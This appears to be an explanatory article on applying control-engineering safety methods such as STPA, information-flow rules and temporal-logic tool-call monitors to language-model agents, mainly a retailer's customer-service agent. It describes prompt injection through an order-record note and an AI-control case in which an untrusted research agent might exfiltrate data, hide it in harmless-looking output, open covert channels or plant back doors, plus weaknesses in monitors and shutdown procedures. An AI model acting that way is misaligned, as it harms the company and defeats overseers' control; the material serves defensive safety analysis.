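# Applying control-engineering safety methods to language-model systems

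## Control engineering, safety engineering and language-model pipelines

Control engineering makes machines and industrial processes behave as intended by measuring what they do and correcting it as they run. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the software that runs a chemical plant. Safety engineering looks for ways such systems could injure people or destroy valuable things, and removes them or limits the damage. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates the origin of safety engineering to around 1950, as a response to the risks of space flight and some military equipment.

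Control and safety engineers often have to rely on a part whose inner workings they cannot inspect, such as purchased software, and they have developed ways to keep the whole system safe even if that part misbehaves. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, are now among these parts. Companies rarely use a model alone; they build it into a language-model pipeline, a deployed system in which the model, its context (the text it receives as input), its tools and the surrounding software act together. If the model chooses the next action in a loop, the pipeline is an agent.

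One example is a retailer's customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. Its likely failures include refunding the wrong person and emailing one customer's address to another.

### The feedback loop

The basic object of control engineering is the feedback loop. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes it as a controller that sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about the result. Actuators carry out the actions and sensors supply the feedback. The controller contains a control algorithm, which selects the next action, and a process model, which is the controller's current estimate of the state of the process. In one of the handbook's examples, a unit controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. It reads the wheel speeds, infers whether the aircraft is skidding, and pulses the brakes if it is. If a sensor reports the wrong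 speed, the process model becomes inaccurate, and the unit issues a command that fits its estimate but endangers the aircraft.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) defines agents as goal-directed decision-makers that use tools and operate in a closed loop. Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived broken. The software around the model assembles a context from the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the order-lookup tool and gives an order number. The model only produces this text. Ordinary software reads it, queries the database and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer context. This time it may produce a call for a £40 refund, and on the next turn a call to send an email. The loop ends when the model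 produces a closing reply or the software stops it. The recorded sequence of calls, arguments and results is called the trace.

| Part of the loop | Aircraft brakes | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Brake control unit | Language model |
| Process model | Estimate of whether the aircraft is skidding | What the model infers from its context |
| Control action | Brake command | Tool call |
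| Actuator | Hydraulic valves | Software that executes the call |
| Controlled process | Wheels | Order records, payments, customers' inboxes |
| Feedback | Wheel speeds | Tool results and customers' replies |

Most of the safety methods that engineers can apply to an agent work between the tool call and its execution. Nowaczyk's design for an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles puts an "execution gateway" there. The gateway checks that the arguments have the right form and that the preconditions hold, and it runs a simulation before allowing any action on a real vehicle. If a check fails, the system takes no action, writes a short explanation and calls a human.

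Other researchers assign the roles differently. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the software around the model, which they call the harness, as the controller, because the model receives only the part of the state that the harness passes to it and keeps no memory between steps unless the harness supplies it. They cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when only the harness changed. These scores don't directly measure safety, but they suggest that engineers should not analyse the model alone. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of physical and networked systems, Du and Chan (2026) treat the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the targets of a fast conventional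 controller. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses language models most literally as controllers. They receive a temperature and a setpoint and return commands for a heater and a fan.

The assignment in the table has a practical advantage for safety because it makes the least predictable part the controller and leaves the harness free to act as the checker.

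### Where the comparison breaks down

Control theory gets its strongest guarantees from equations of motion. In the simplest form of the model that Du and Chan use, the state x of a system changes as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d

where u is the control input, f describes how the state drifts by itself, g describes how the input acts on it, and d is a disturbance. If engineers know f and g and can put a bound on d, they can often prove that the state will stay within a given region.

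Du and Chan extend this reasoning to language models by treating a model's mistake as one more disturbance. The model sets some parameter of the conventional controller, such as a target value, and gets it wrong by an amount δ. If the controller's output changes by at most L units for each unit of change in the parameter, the mistake alters the control input by at most L times the size of δ, and the older theory then applies to that disturbance. They say this is a template for a proof, not a theorem. They also name the lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem of their field, even though proofs there can draw on physics.

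No physical laws describe how the customer-service agent's actions affect a customer, so nobody can write down f and g for a customer's reply or the effect of an apology. The agent's errors also have no natural size. A target of 25 degrees instead of 20 is off by five, but no such number exists for an email sent to the wrong customer. Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty. They call an agent's run stable if its expected distance from a set of goal-consistent states never grows, but they let the distance be any measure that suits the task. One could perhaps invent such a measure for a refund, but it is hard to see what it would be for a leaked home address.

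An agent's state is also open-ended. A brake controller deals with a short list of speeds and pressures that its designers fixed in advance. The agent's state includes every word of its context, the contents of the retailer's databases and whatever customers have already read, and its designers cannot list every value a free-text message might take. Software can reverse some changes to this state, such as a payment, but not others, such as a customer having read an email.

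The third difference, and the most awkward for safety, is that an agent's model receives both instructions and data as text in a single context. A faulty wheel-speed sensor can report a wrong number, but no number it reports can change the brake unit's job. In an agent, a note in an order record might contain an instruction to forward the customer's purchase history to an outside address, and the model may make that tool call. This is prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in the data it reads for instructions. Anyone who can write into the data can use the feedback channel to send the model commands. Prompt injection also makes it harder to treat the model's error as a bounded disturbance, since an attacker who chooses the text has some control over the error, and a bound that engineers estimated on ordinary inputs may not hold.

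Despite all this, the structure of the control loop carries over to language-model systems. An engineer can still diagram who commands what and which feedback each command is based on, and add a check between a command and its effect.

### Safety and reliability

People often use "reliability" and "safety" interchangeably. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define reliability as the probability that a component satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. They treat safety as a property of the whole system that cannot be assessed by examining a single component, such as a valve.

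Their standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, the touchdown sensors produced brief false signals. The software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines, 40 metres above the surface according to Leveson and Thomas. The legs worked and the software met its requirements, but the designers had missed an interaction between the two. Leveson and Thomas also describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device disabled them and they could not drive off at the other end. Accidents of this kind explain why ASK Magazine's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), published by NASA, makes managing hazards the primary concern of system safety and puts less emphasis on eliminating component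 failures. A hazard is a system state that, under bad enough conditions, leads to a loss.

The retailer's agent can fail in the same way. A customer asks for the details of a past order. The lookup tool returns the full record, as specified, including the home address and telephone number of a friend to whom someone else on the account sent a gift. The model summarizes the record clearly and accurately, and the email tool sends the summary to the customer. Every part has met its specification, but the friend's address has leaked. A more accurate model would not prevent this, because the summary was already accurate. McDermid and colleagues describe a branch of safety engineering, most developed in the car industry, that addresses this kind of problem by examining whether a system is safe when it operates exactly as intended.

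Reliability and safety can also conflict. An agent that gives up on a third of its conversations and passes them to a human is unreliable, but it may be safer than one that always finishes the job.

Component failure still matters in language-model pipelines, which are prone to both failures of individual components and harmful interactions among working ones. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute many of the worst recent accidents to interactions among working parts, but they consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves.

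### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Engineers can try to make the model itself trustworthy, or they can assume that it will sometimes be wrong and design the system so that its mistakes do little harm. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) draws this distinction for physical systems and illustrates it with a car. AI can run the adaptive cruise control, where it gives a smoother ride, while radar and simple rules handle collision avoidance. If the AI misbehaves, the simple layer brakes. The mistake is then a reliability problem that annoys the driver, and engineers can tolerate far more reliability problems than safety problems. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge the drawback that a monitor vetting each output will also reject good actions that it fails to recognise as good.

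Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that as systems contain more AI, people shift their effort from safe use towards safe AI, when they should do the opposite. They recommend that designers treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs, using conventional software where possible and a different AI system otherwise.

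Their argument rests on the limits of testing, which the longer 2024 report explains. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the best prediction is a roughly even chance of another n hours without one. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers don't have to rely on testing alone because they understand their designs in detail, but nobody yet understands a language model that well. A retailer can accept a higher failure rate but would still need many tests. If its agent handles a million conversations a year, the retailer would need about a million leak-free test conversations that resemble the real ones to have even odds of a year without a leak, and it might have to repeat the tests after changing the model.

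Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that better models will remove the problem, because serious faults may be numerous and individually rare. They borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems go badly wrong about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the makers of the first system will have seen practically all of its faults, while the makers of the second will have seen about 1%. The numbers are illustrative and do not establish which kind of system a language model is.

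How well outside checks work depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Self-driving cars are near the first end, with a good deal of conventional engineering around the AI. Systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, are further along, and an analyst can use that purpose to work out which harms to look for. Thin wrappers around a general language model come next, and at the far end is a generic model with a prompt and the ability to press buttons on a screen. Toward that end, there is less conventional software that could do the checking, and correct output is harder to define. The customer-service agent is a thin wrapper, but it has a definite job and only three tools, so it is easier to check than one would expect from its architecture.

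### The case for working on the model

The opposing argument starts with general-purpose agents, at the far end of the continuum. A check needs a rule, and these agents have no single specification from which to derive one. Someone who tells an agent to sort out their correspondence could not say in advance what would count as doing it correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for such systems, and that people tend to know it only when they see it.

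The hazards of a general-purpose model also depend on its use, as the longer report notes, so protections shipped with the model have to be as general as the model. An outside guard often cannot tell what the use is either. A request to rewrite a passage may come from someone improving their English or someone hiding plagiarism, and a guard that sees only the request and the passage cannot distinguish the two. In such cases much depends on when training has taught the model to refuse, ask a question or go ahead, because an outside check can stop a forbidden action but cannot make the many permitted ones sensible.

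Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a guardrail inside the model shares the model's inputs and its understanding of the situation, so one error can defeat both. They accept that such guardrails bring benefits but deny that anyone can give assurance of them. Their alternative, an outside checker, has a similar weakness when the checker has to be another AI system. They claim only modest assurance for it then, and only if the two systems tend to fail on different occasions. McDermid and colleagues caution from experience against certifying any part in isolation. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, only the rear wheels or an axle. Analysing all the possible uses of the motor, which has far fewer than a language model, proved more complex than analysing one actual design.

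In the retailer's agent, the answer to the dispute depends on the tool. For refunds, ordinary code can compare the amount with the price of the order and confirm that the customer has logged in, so the model's dispositions hardly matter. Code can also check the address to which an email is going, but not whether the text tells the recipient something they should not know. For that, the retailer depends on the model's behaviour, on restricting what the model can see, or on a second reader that is equally fallible. The vaguer an agent's job, the more of its actions ordinary code cannot fully check.

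### Methods for checking from outside

Control and safety engineers have several methods for building and justifying such checks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) finds hazards in the interactions between controllers and what they control. Formal rules over traces let software reject a forbidden sequence of actions, such as a refund before the customer has logged in. Information-flow control labels data by secrecy and trust and blocks the flows that the labels forbid. Runtime monitors check whether a running system is unsafe or about to become so. The Simplex architecture switches from a capable, untrusted controller to a simple, trusted one when a monitor detects trouble. Control barrier functions and reachability analysis identify states from which failure is still avoidable, and some researchers apply them to the language model's internal state. A safety case is a structured argument,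 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

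## Finding hazards and turning them into constraints

Before engineers can put a check between a tool call and its execution, they have to decide what the check should forbid. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working this out from the harms people want to avoid. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. Analysts choose the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as a set of feedback loops, list how each command could be unsafe, and look for the causes.

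### The four steps

A loss can be anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and turning each value into a loss. The retailer's customers value their privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of their personal details.

The analysts then look for hazards, the states of the whole system that can lead to that loss. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear power plant. The plant's engineers can control whether radioactive material is released, so the release is the hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind and where people live, which the engineers cannot control. Klein (2025), in slides for a conference of engineers who keep online services running, adds that hazard states "give you time". For the retailer, one hazard is an outgoing email that contains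 personal details of someone other than its recipient. Software can still stop the email while it waits in a queue.

Analysts turn a hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it. If the hazard is that an outgoing email contains personal details of someone other than the recipient, the constraint is that outgoing emails must not contain such details. Analysts can add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as requiring that the leak be detected and the affected person warned. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early, because analysts may then overlook a better one.

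The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback each controller receives. The commands it shows may not always be obeyed. The diagram usually includes people. At the retailer, managers set the refund policy, a supervisor can suspend the agent, and the agent commands its tools. For each controller, the analysts write down its responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and which feedback would provide that information. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a supervisor who can suspend the agent but never sees what it sends.

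In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The aircraft examples below come from Leveson and Thomas.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Aircraft brake unit | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not brake after landing | Does not tell a customer that someone has changed their delivery address |
| Given wrongly | Brakes during a normal take-off | Emails one customer's address to another |
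| Wrong time or order | Brakes too late after touchdown | Issues a refund before the customer has logged in |
| Wrong duration | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed enough | Keeps access to a customer's records after the conversation ends |

Duration matters only for commands that continue over time, and most tool calls finish immediately. Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026), a meeting of the method's users, give an example from software operations in which an engineer stops too soon while returning a service to its previous version, leaving part of the service running the faulty version.

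Each entry must state a context, because an action such as sending an email is dangerous only in some circumstances. If a command were always unsafe, engineers would leave it out of the design. The analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard against it already exists, because the safeguard may fail. They then invert each entry into a constraint on the relevant controller, such as "the agent must not issue a refund before the customer has logged in".

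The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. Working backwards from the email that gives away the home address of a friend who received a gift, the analysts might find that the model treated everything in the record as the customer's own because the lookup tool returns a single record without marking whose details are whose. In STPA terms, the controller's process model is wrong because the feedback it needs does not exist. The remedy is then to change the lookup tool, which could leave out the friend's details or label them.

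Loss scenarios also include correct commands that are carried out incorrectly. For instance, the agent might give the right email address, but the email tool replaces it with an old one from the customer's account. To cover security, analysts ask how an adversary could inject, alter or intercept each piece of feedback. They consider prompt injection at this step, as another way a controller can be misled about its situation.

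### How this differs from listing component failures

Older methods focus on component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers consider how each part could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace it back through combinations of failures. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture corrodes a tank, the corrosion weakens the metal, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers can estimate the probability of each event in such a chain and add a barrier to prevent it.

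This works when parts fail at random and more or less independently. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people fail neither randomly nor independently. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot fired a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software did what its designers had intended and substituted a missile in a better position, which was live.

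A list of component failures for the retailer's agent would include a lookup that times out, a malformed tool call and an email that bounces. The list would be useful, but it would omit the friend's address because no component failed.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. For details, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method. There is some support from industry. Google's reliability engineers have adopted STPA for software, according to an article they published with the computing association USENIX. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.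 That judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas was one of the pilot's two authors.

### A calendar agent that leaks a medical appointment

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, start from people's values and use a shortened form of STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

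The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease from noon to one o'clock, which conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work properly. The user gave permission only to move the meeting.

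Doshi and colleagues begin with the stakeholders. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. After asking which behaviours of the agent could cause these losses, they arrive at two requirements:

1. Notification emails include only the essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
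2. Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

The privacy and notification requirements are both needed, because an agent that never sent an email would keep the user's secrets but leave Bob waiting in an empty room. Of the four kinds of unsafe action, the privacy requirement guards against wrongly sending an email, and the notification requirement guards against failing to send one.

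Ordinary software cannot tell whether information is private or whether an email is prompt enough, so Doshi and colleagues replace each requirement with a more exact rule. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data flow. All details of an event are labeled as hidden from anyone not attending it. Anything derived from those details must be hidden from at least the same people, and no email may contain data hidden from its recipient. The user can confirm or change these labels. The notification requirement becomes a rule that one email to every attendee must directly follow each update.

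Under the data-flow rule, software doesn't have to interpret the appointment, only check whether Bob is on its list of attendees. A second language model reading the outgoing email might miss that an event's title is sensitive, or might block a harmless email. But the rule protects a dentist's appointment as strictly as the treatment, so a user who is happy to tell Bob about the dentist has to confirm it. It also does nothing about an indiscreet remark in the description of Bob's own meeting, since he is attending that. And the software has to track which parts of an email derive from which event, which is hard once a model has read the whole calendar and written new text (the problem of label propagation in information-flow control).

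### Block, require, allow, confirm

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers of enforcement.

| Tier | Effect | Example from the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Software always refuses the action | Private data may not flow into an email |
| Require | The action must happen | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allow | The action goes ahead without a question to the user | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
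| Confirm | The user decides | Including private information in an email |

The four tiers are meant to save the user's attention. People who have to approve every tool call soon stop reading what they approve, so Doshi and colleagues want the system to ask for approval only when the answer could cause or prevent a real loss.

Developers still have to decide how strict to be. A cautious policy would block every email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. Applied literally, this conflicts with the ordering rule, because the agent normally has to list the events to find a clash and could then never send the notice that the rule requires. A looser policy hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Others allow only emails that follow approved templates, or require confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. An analyst who had written down only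 the privacy hazard might well have chosen the strictest policy without noticing the conflict.

To apply any of these rules, software needs to know what each tool does and how sensitive its data is. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which tool descriptions are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what each tool can do (such as read or write), how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. Software could then block data labelled private from reaching a tool that writes to the outside world. If data were labelled as possibly identifying a person, the software would ask the user.

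The reliability of the labels depends on who supplies them. A company can probably trust its own labels, but an agent that picks tools from an open market would rely on labels written by strangers. Doshi and colleagues suggest limiting agents to trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels first.

### What the Alloy analysis proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model contains the steps of a run, the tools, and messages with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool and had Alloy's analyser search for a run with one. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found examples, such as private data in an email to an outsider. When they added the rules and the confirmation steps, it found none. Useful runs remained possible, including one in which the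 agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants.

The analyser tries every run up to a chosen size, which is why the analysis is called bounded. It would miss a leak that needed more steps, events or messages than the limit allows. The usual justification is that design mistakes tend to show up in small examples. This is plausible, but it isn't a proof, so the statement by Doshi and colleagues that violations "cannot occur with the given tools" holds only within the bound.

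The analysis also concerns a description of the system. It takes the labels as correct and assumes that some component intercepts every tool call and applies the rules. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built that component, which they list as their next step. So the result is good evidence that the rules fit together and leave the agent something to do. Whether real software can follow private data through a model's paraphrase is a separate question, which Alloy could not have answered because the language model's behaviour is not in the description. (Checks on real agents, including ones that use solvers, need other evidence.)

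### Data theft by an agent inside an AI company

Mylius applies STPA to an AI company that uses an agent in its research. The agent can read and write the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The scenario comes from Korbak and colleagues' earlier sketch of a safety case for "AI control", which means surrounding a model with safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to defeat them.

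Mylius concentrates on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and assumes that a threat model has already supplied a list of 18 hazards. The four that Mylius prints are that the agent

- sends sensitive data to outsiders,
- opens unauthorised channels of communication,
- hides sensitive data in output that looks harmless, or
- plants back doors that would make later theft easier.

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. For example, the hazard of direct transmission becomes the constraint that the agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities.

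The control structure covers the whole company, including the monitoring software, the human auditor who reviews suspicious work and the team that can shut the agent down. Mylius went through the four kinds of unsafe action for these controllers and found causes that the safety-case sketch had not spelled out. The team might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown for organisational reasons, because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist. The software might order a reset of the agent's memory that fails because of a bug, with no feedback to show whether the reset worked. The design also treats the auditor as a reliable judge, although the agent's output could sway their judgement.

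A retailer could easily have the same organisational problem, with a supervisor who can suspend the agent but is reluctant to do so in the week before Christmas. Technical tests of the agent would not reveal this problem.

Korbak and colleagues did not intend their earlier sketch to be exhaustive, as Mylius acknowledges, so the comparison with it is less impressive than it may sound. Mylius also does not claim that STPA is the only systematic method that could have found these causes. He worked out scenarios for only four unsafe actions, chosen as illustrations, and analysed a hypothetical deployment. The study supports the view that STPA leads analysts to ask about people and feedback, but it does not estimate how many hazards the method misses.

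### Language models as hazard analysts

A thorough analysis is long even for a small system. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, point out that a system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe actions, four for each command, and 320 loss scenarios. An obvious response is to have a language model write the actions and scenarios.

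Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the aircraft-brake example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and asked for 50 unsafe actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 78% of the unsafe actions and 98% of the scenarios to be correct and useful. The second figure is too high, because the reviewers accepted 22 scenarios that have little to do with aircraft brakes. These were linked to hazards from other systems that the prompt also included, and one was about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data. More importantly, the percentages don't measure how many unsafe actions and loss scenarios the model missed.

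In a separate test, the model proposed links between hazards and losses, some of which were missing from the handbook. The handbook's radiation therapy example, for instance, did not link a non-patient's exposure to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". A second reader of any kind can help catch what experts overlook.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, take more care to prevent such omissions. In their tool, ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. They then ran STPA on the tool itself, treating the model, the validation software, the step that releases reports and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards they found include an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved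 errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. From these they derived eight principles for governing such tools, such as keeping an audit log and treating descriptions as untrusted. They present these alongside 21 principles for the content of an analysis.

To test whether models would arrive at the same principles, pairs of models analysed the tool, and their results were searched for matching phrases. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight governance principles and 18 of the 21 others. GPT-4o and its smaller version recovered three of the eight and 12 of the 21. The Claude pair also recovered all eight from the description of a different tool, a code reviewer, even though that description never mentioned audit logging, keeping the model version fixed or prompt injection.

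Other results also show that the measurements are unsettled. On three conventional systems, including an infusion pump, the average number of unsafe actions identified per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. In an earlier run, the tool appeared to find more governance hazards as its instructions grew stronger, but a repeat under fixed settings did not reproduce this pattern. Lengthening the tool's description from 66 words to 490, without adding any components, raised the number of governance principles found from four to eight, although a 227-word version yielded only three. As Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge, no safety experts have scored the same analyses. It is therefore unclear whether 183 unsafe actions is a thorough count or a padded one, or what either model missed.

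### Completeness and the case for narrow agents

The main objection to this approach is that an analysis can cover only what the analysts think of. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", meaning only that any unsafe use of a command will fall under one of the four. The analysts can still overlook a command, a context or a loss. If no one at the retailer thinks of gift recipients as stakeholders, the analysis may never cover their addresses, however diligently the team fills in the table.

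Free text makes the difficulty worse. Analysts can consider a brake command that is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, but the body of an email has no such short list of possible errors. The category "given wrongly" includes the error that matters, along with countless others that nobody has written down.

More structure helps to some extent. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a formal procedure for writing loss scenarios, a step that had relied heavily on the analyst's judgement. In tests, the procedure made the work more rigorous and repeatable and often caught flaws that nobody had known about, though it has more rules and takes longer to teach. The slots that Tetteh and colleagues use serve a similar purpose for unsafe actions. Both make it harder to forget a question about something already in the diagram, but analysts have to learn what the diagram is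 missing from other sources, such as incidents, customers' complaints or a colleague who knows the system differently. They then have to revise their work, and Leveson and Thomas do present the method as iterative.

The objection is stronger for a general-purpose agent. STPA starts from a list of stakeholders and what they stand to lose, and there is no settled list for an agent that might book a holiday and then edit a contract. Doshi and colleagues accept this and argue that developers should build agents for particular tasks, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for anything broader. They also argue that task-specific agents are still useful to companies.

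This approach seems right for the retailer and the calendar, but it has drawbacks. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some autonomy and usefulness in exchange for guarantees, and that in some high-stakes settings the right decision may be to use no agent. A company with many tasks would need many agents, and someone would have to revisit an agent's analysis whenever it gained a tool. The number of possible pairs of consecutive tool calls, counting repeats, rises from nine with three tools to 900 with thirty. The approach also offers little to people who want an assistant because they can't predict what they will ask it to do.

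Mylius's study suggests a partial solution. Its research agent has a broad job, but the analysis could still produce a clear constraint because it started from something the company wanted to protect. A company can often say which data must never leave the company, even when it can't predict what its agent will do next week. It would still have to label that data correctly, and the constraint would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong files or giving a customer bad advice.

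## Checking sequences of actions against formal rules

Many constraints from a hazard analysis concern the order of events. A check given only a proposed refund can compare the amount with the order price, but it cannot determine whether the customer logged in first. That requires the trace of actions and a version of the rule precise enough for software to evaluate. Researchers in runtime verification, which compares running programs with formal specifications, have worked on such rules for more than twenty years. Since 2025, several groups have applied the field's methods to tool-calling agents.

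### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happen. Formally, every trace that violates it has an initial part that makes the violation certain, whatever follows. "Never refund before authentication" is a safety property, because a login after the refund does not change the order of events. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as a confirmation email after every refund. No unfinished trace can violate it, because the email could still be sent.

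*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of such monitors to the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who showed in 2000 that a monitor which can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties, because it has access only to past actions. Every violation of a safety property has a first action that makes it final, and the monitor can halt the run just before that action. A liveness property has no such action, and halting the run after a refund guarantees a violation because the customer will never get the email.

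Later researchers gave monitors more powers. A monitor that can insert actions could send the confirmation itself. One that can hold actions back could keep the refund in a queue until the agent has written the email, then release both. However, a monitor can compose a standard confirmation but not a reply to a complaint, and it cannot hold back a call whose result the agent needs to continue.

An agent's run also ends, so a checker can eventually tell whether the agent has met a duty. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats an unmet duty as pending while the session continues and as a failure if the session closes without it. The paper's system, ContrAgent, reminds the agent of pending duties at the end, although the agent may ignore the reminder. A designer can also give the duty a deadline. "Confirm the refund in the next action"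 is a safety property, and ContrAgent can enforce it by rejecting every other call. However, the agent then cannot look up the customer's email address between the refund and the confirmation.

### Temporal rules and solvers

Engineers write these requirements in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Three patterns cover many of a retailer's requirements.

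| Pattern | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Each call of one kind needs an earlier call of another | A login before each refund |
| After | Each call of one kind needs a later call of another | A confirmation after each refund |
| Always | Every call of a kind meets a condition | No refund exceeds the price of the order |

The patterns become more useful when they can compare values from different calls. For example, a login should count only if the person who placed the order is the one who logged in, so the rule has to compare an argument of one call with the result of another.

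Software can test such a rule with a satisfiability solver, which either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) also handle numbers and text, so a formula can include a refund amount or an email address. Sometimes the solver stops without an answer, and the designer has to decide what the monitor does then.

### AGENT-C and the order-details rule

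Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built AGENT-C, a system that runs a solver while the model is writing a tool call. One of their examples is from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether outputs follow a written policy, immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking the customer's identity.

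The corresponding AGENT-C rule is a "before" rule with conditions. In slightly simplified notation, with o for the order number, it is

∀t [ call(t) = get_order_details(o) → ∃s < t ( call(s) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ result(s) ≠ error ∧ owner(o) = result(s) ) ]

Before the agent asks for the details of an order, it must have successfully looked up a user by email, and that user must own the order. The full rule also requires that the order exist. A small function finds the owner by reading the record in the shop's database, without changing it.

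If the model proposes the order lookup as its first call, AGENT-C combines the trace so far, the proposed call and the rule into one formula. It then uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula. The rule requires an event before the lookup, but the lookup would be the first event, so the formula has no solution. AGENT-C discards the call before any tool runs.

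AGENT-C then makes the model try again. With an open-weight model, it can access the model's internal probabilities, so it deletes the text back to the name of the tool and generates from there, with a penalty against repeating the same violation. Commercial providers do not expose enough of these probabilities, so with their models AGENT-C discards the whole response and prompts again. If the model now proposes to find the user by Sofia's email address, the formula has a solution, so the call goes ahead and returns her user number. When the model asks for the order a second time, the solver accepts the call because the database lists the same user as the owner, but it would reject a request for someone else's order.

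AGENT-C also rejects a call if the solver finds no solution within its two-minute limit. After too many rejections, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call AGENT-C allows leaves the trace compliant, meaning some continuation could still satisfy all the rules. A trace can be compliant while a duty is still pending, so "after" rules need a further check. When the model tries to finish, AGENT-C uses the solver to check whether the trace can end there without breaking a rule. The proof covers every run that ends normally. A run that ends with a duty still pending gets an error status, but the duty remains undone.

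### Results on customer-service tasks

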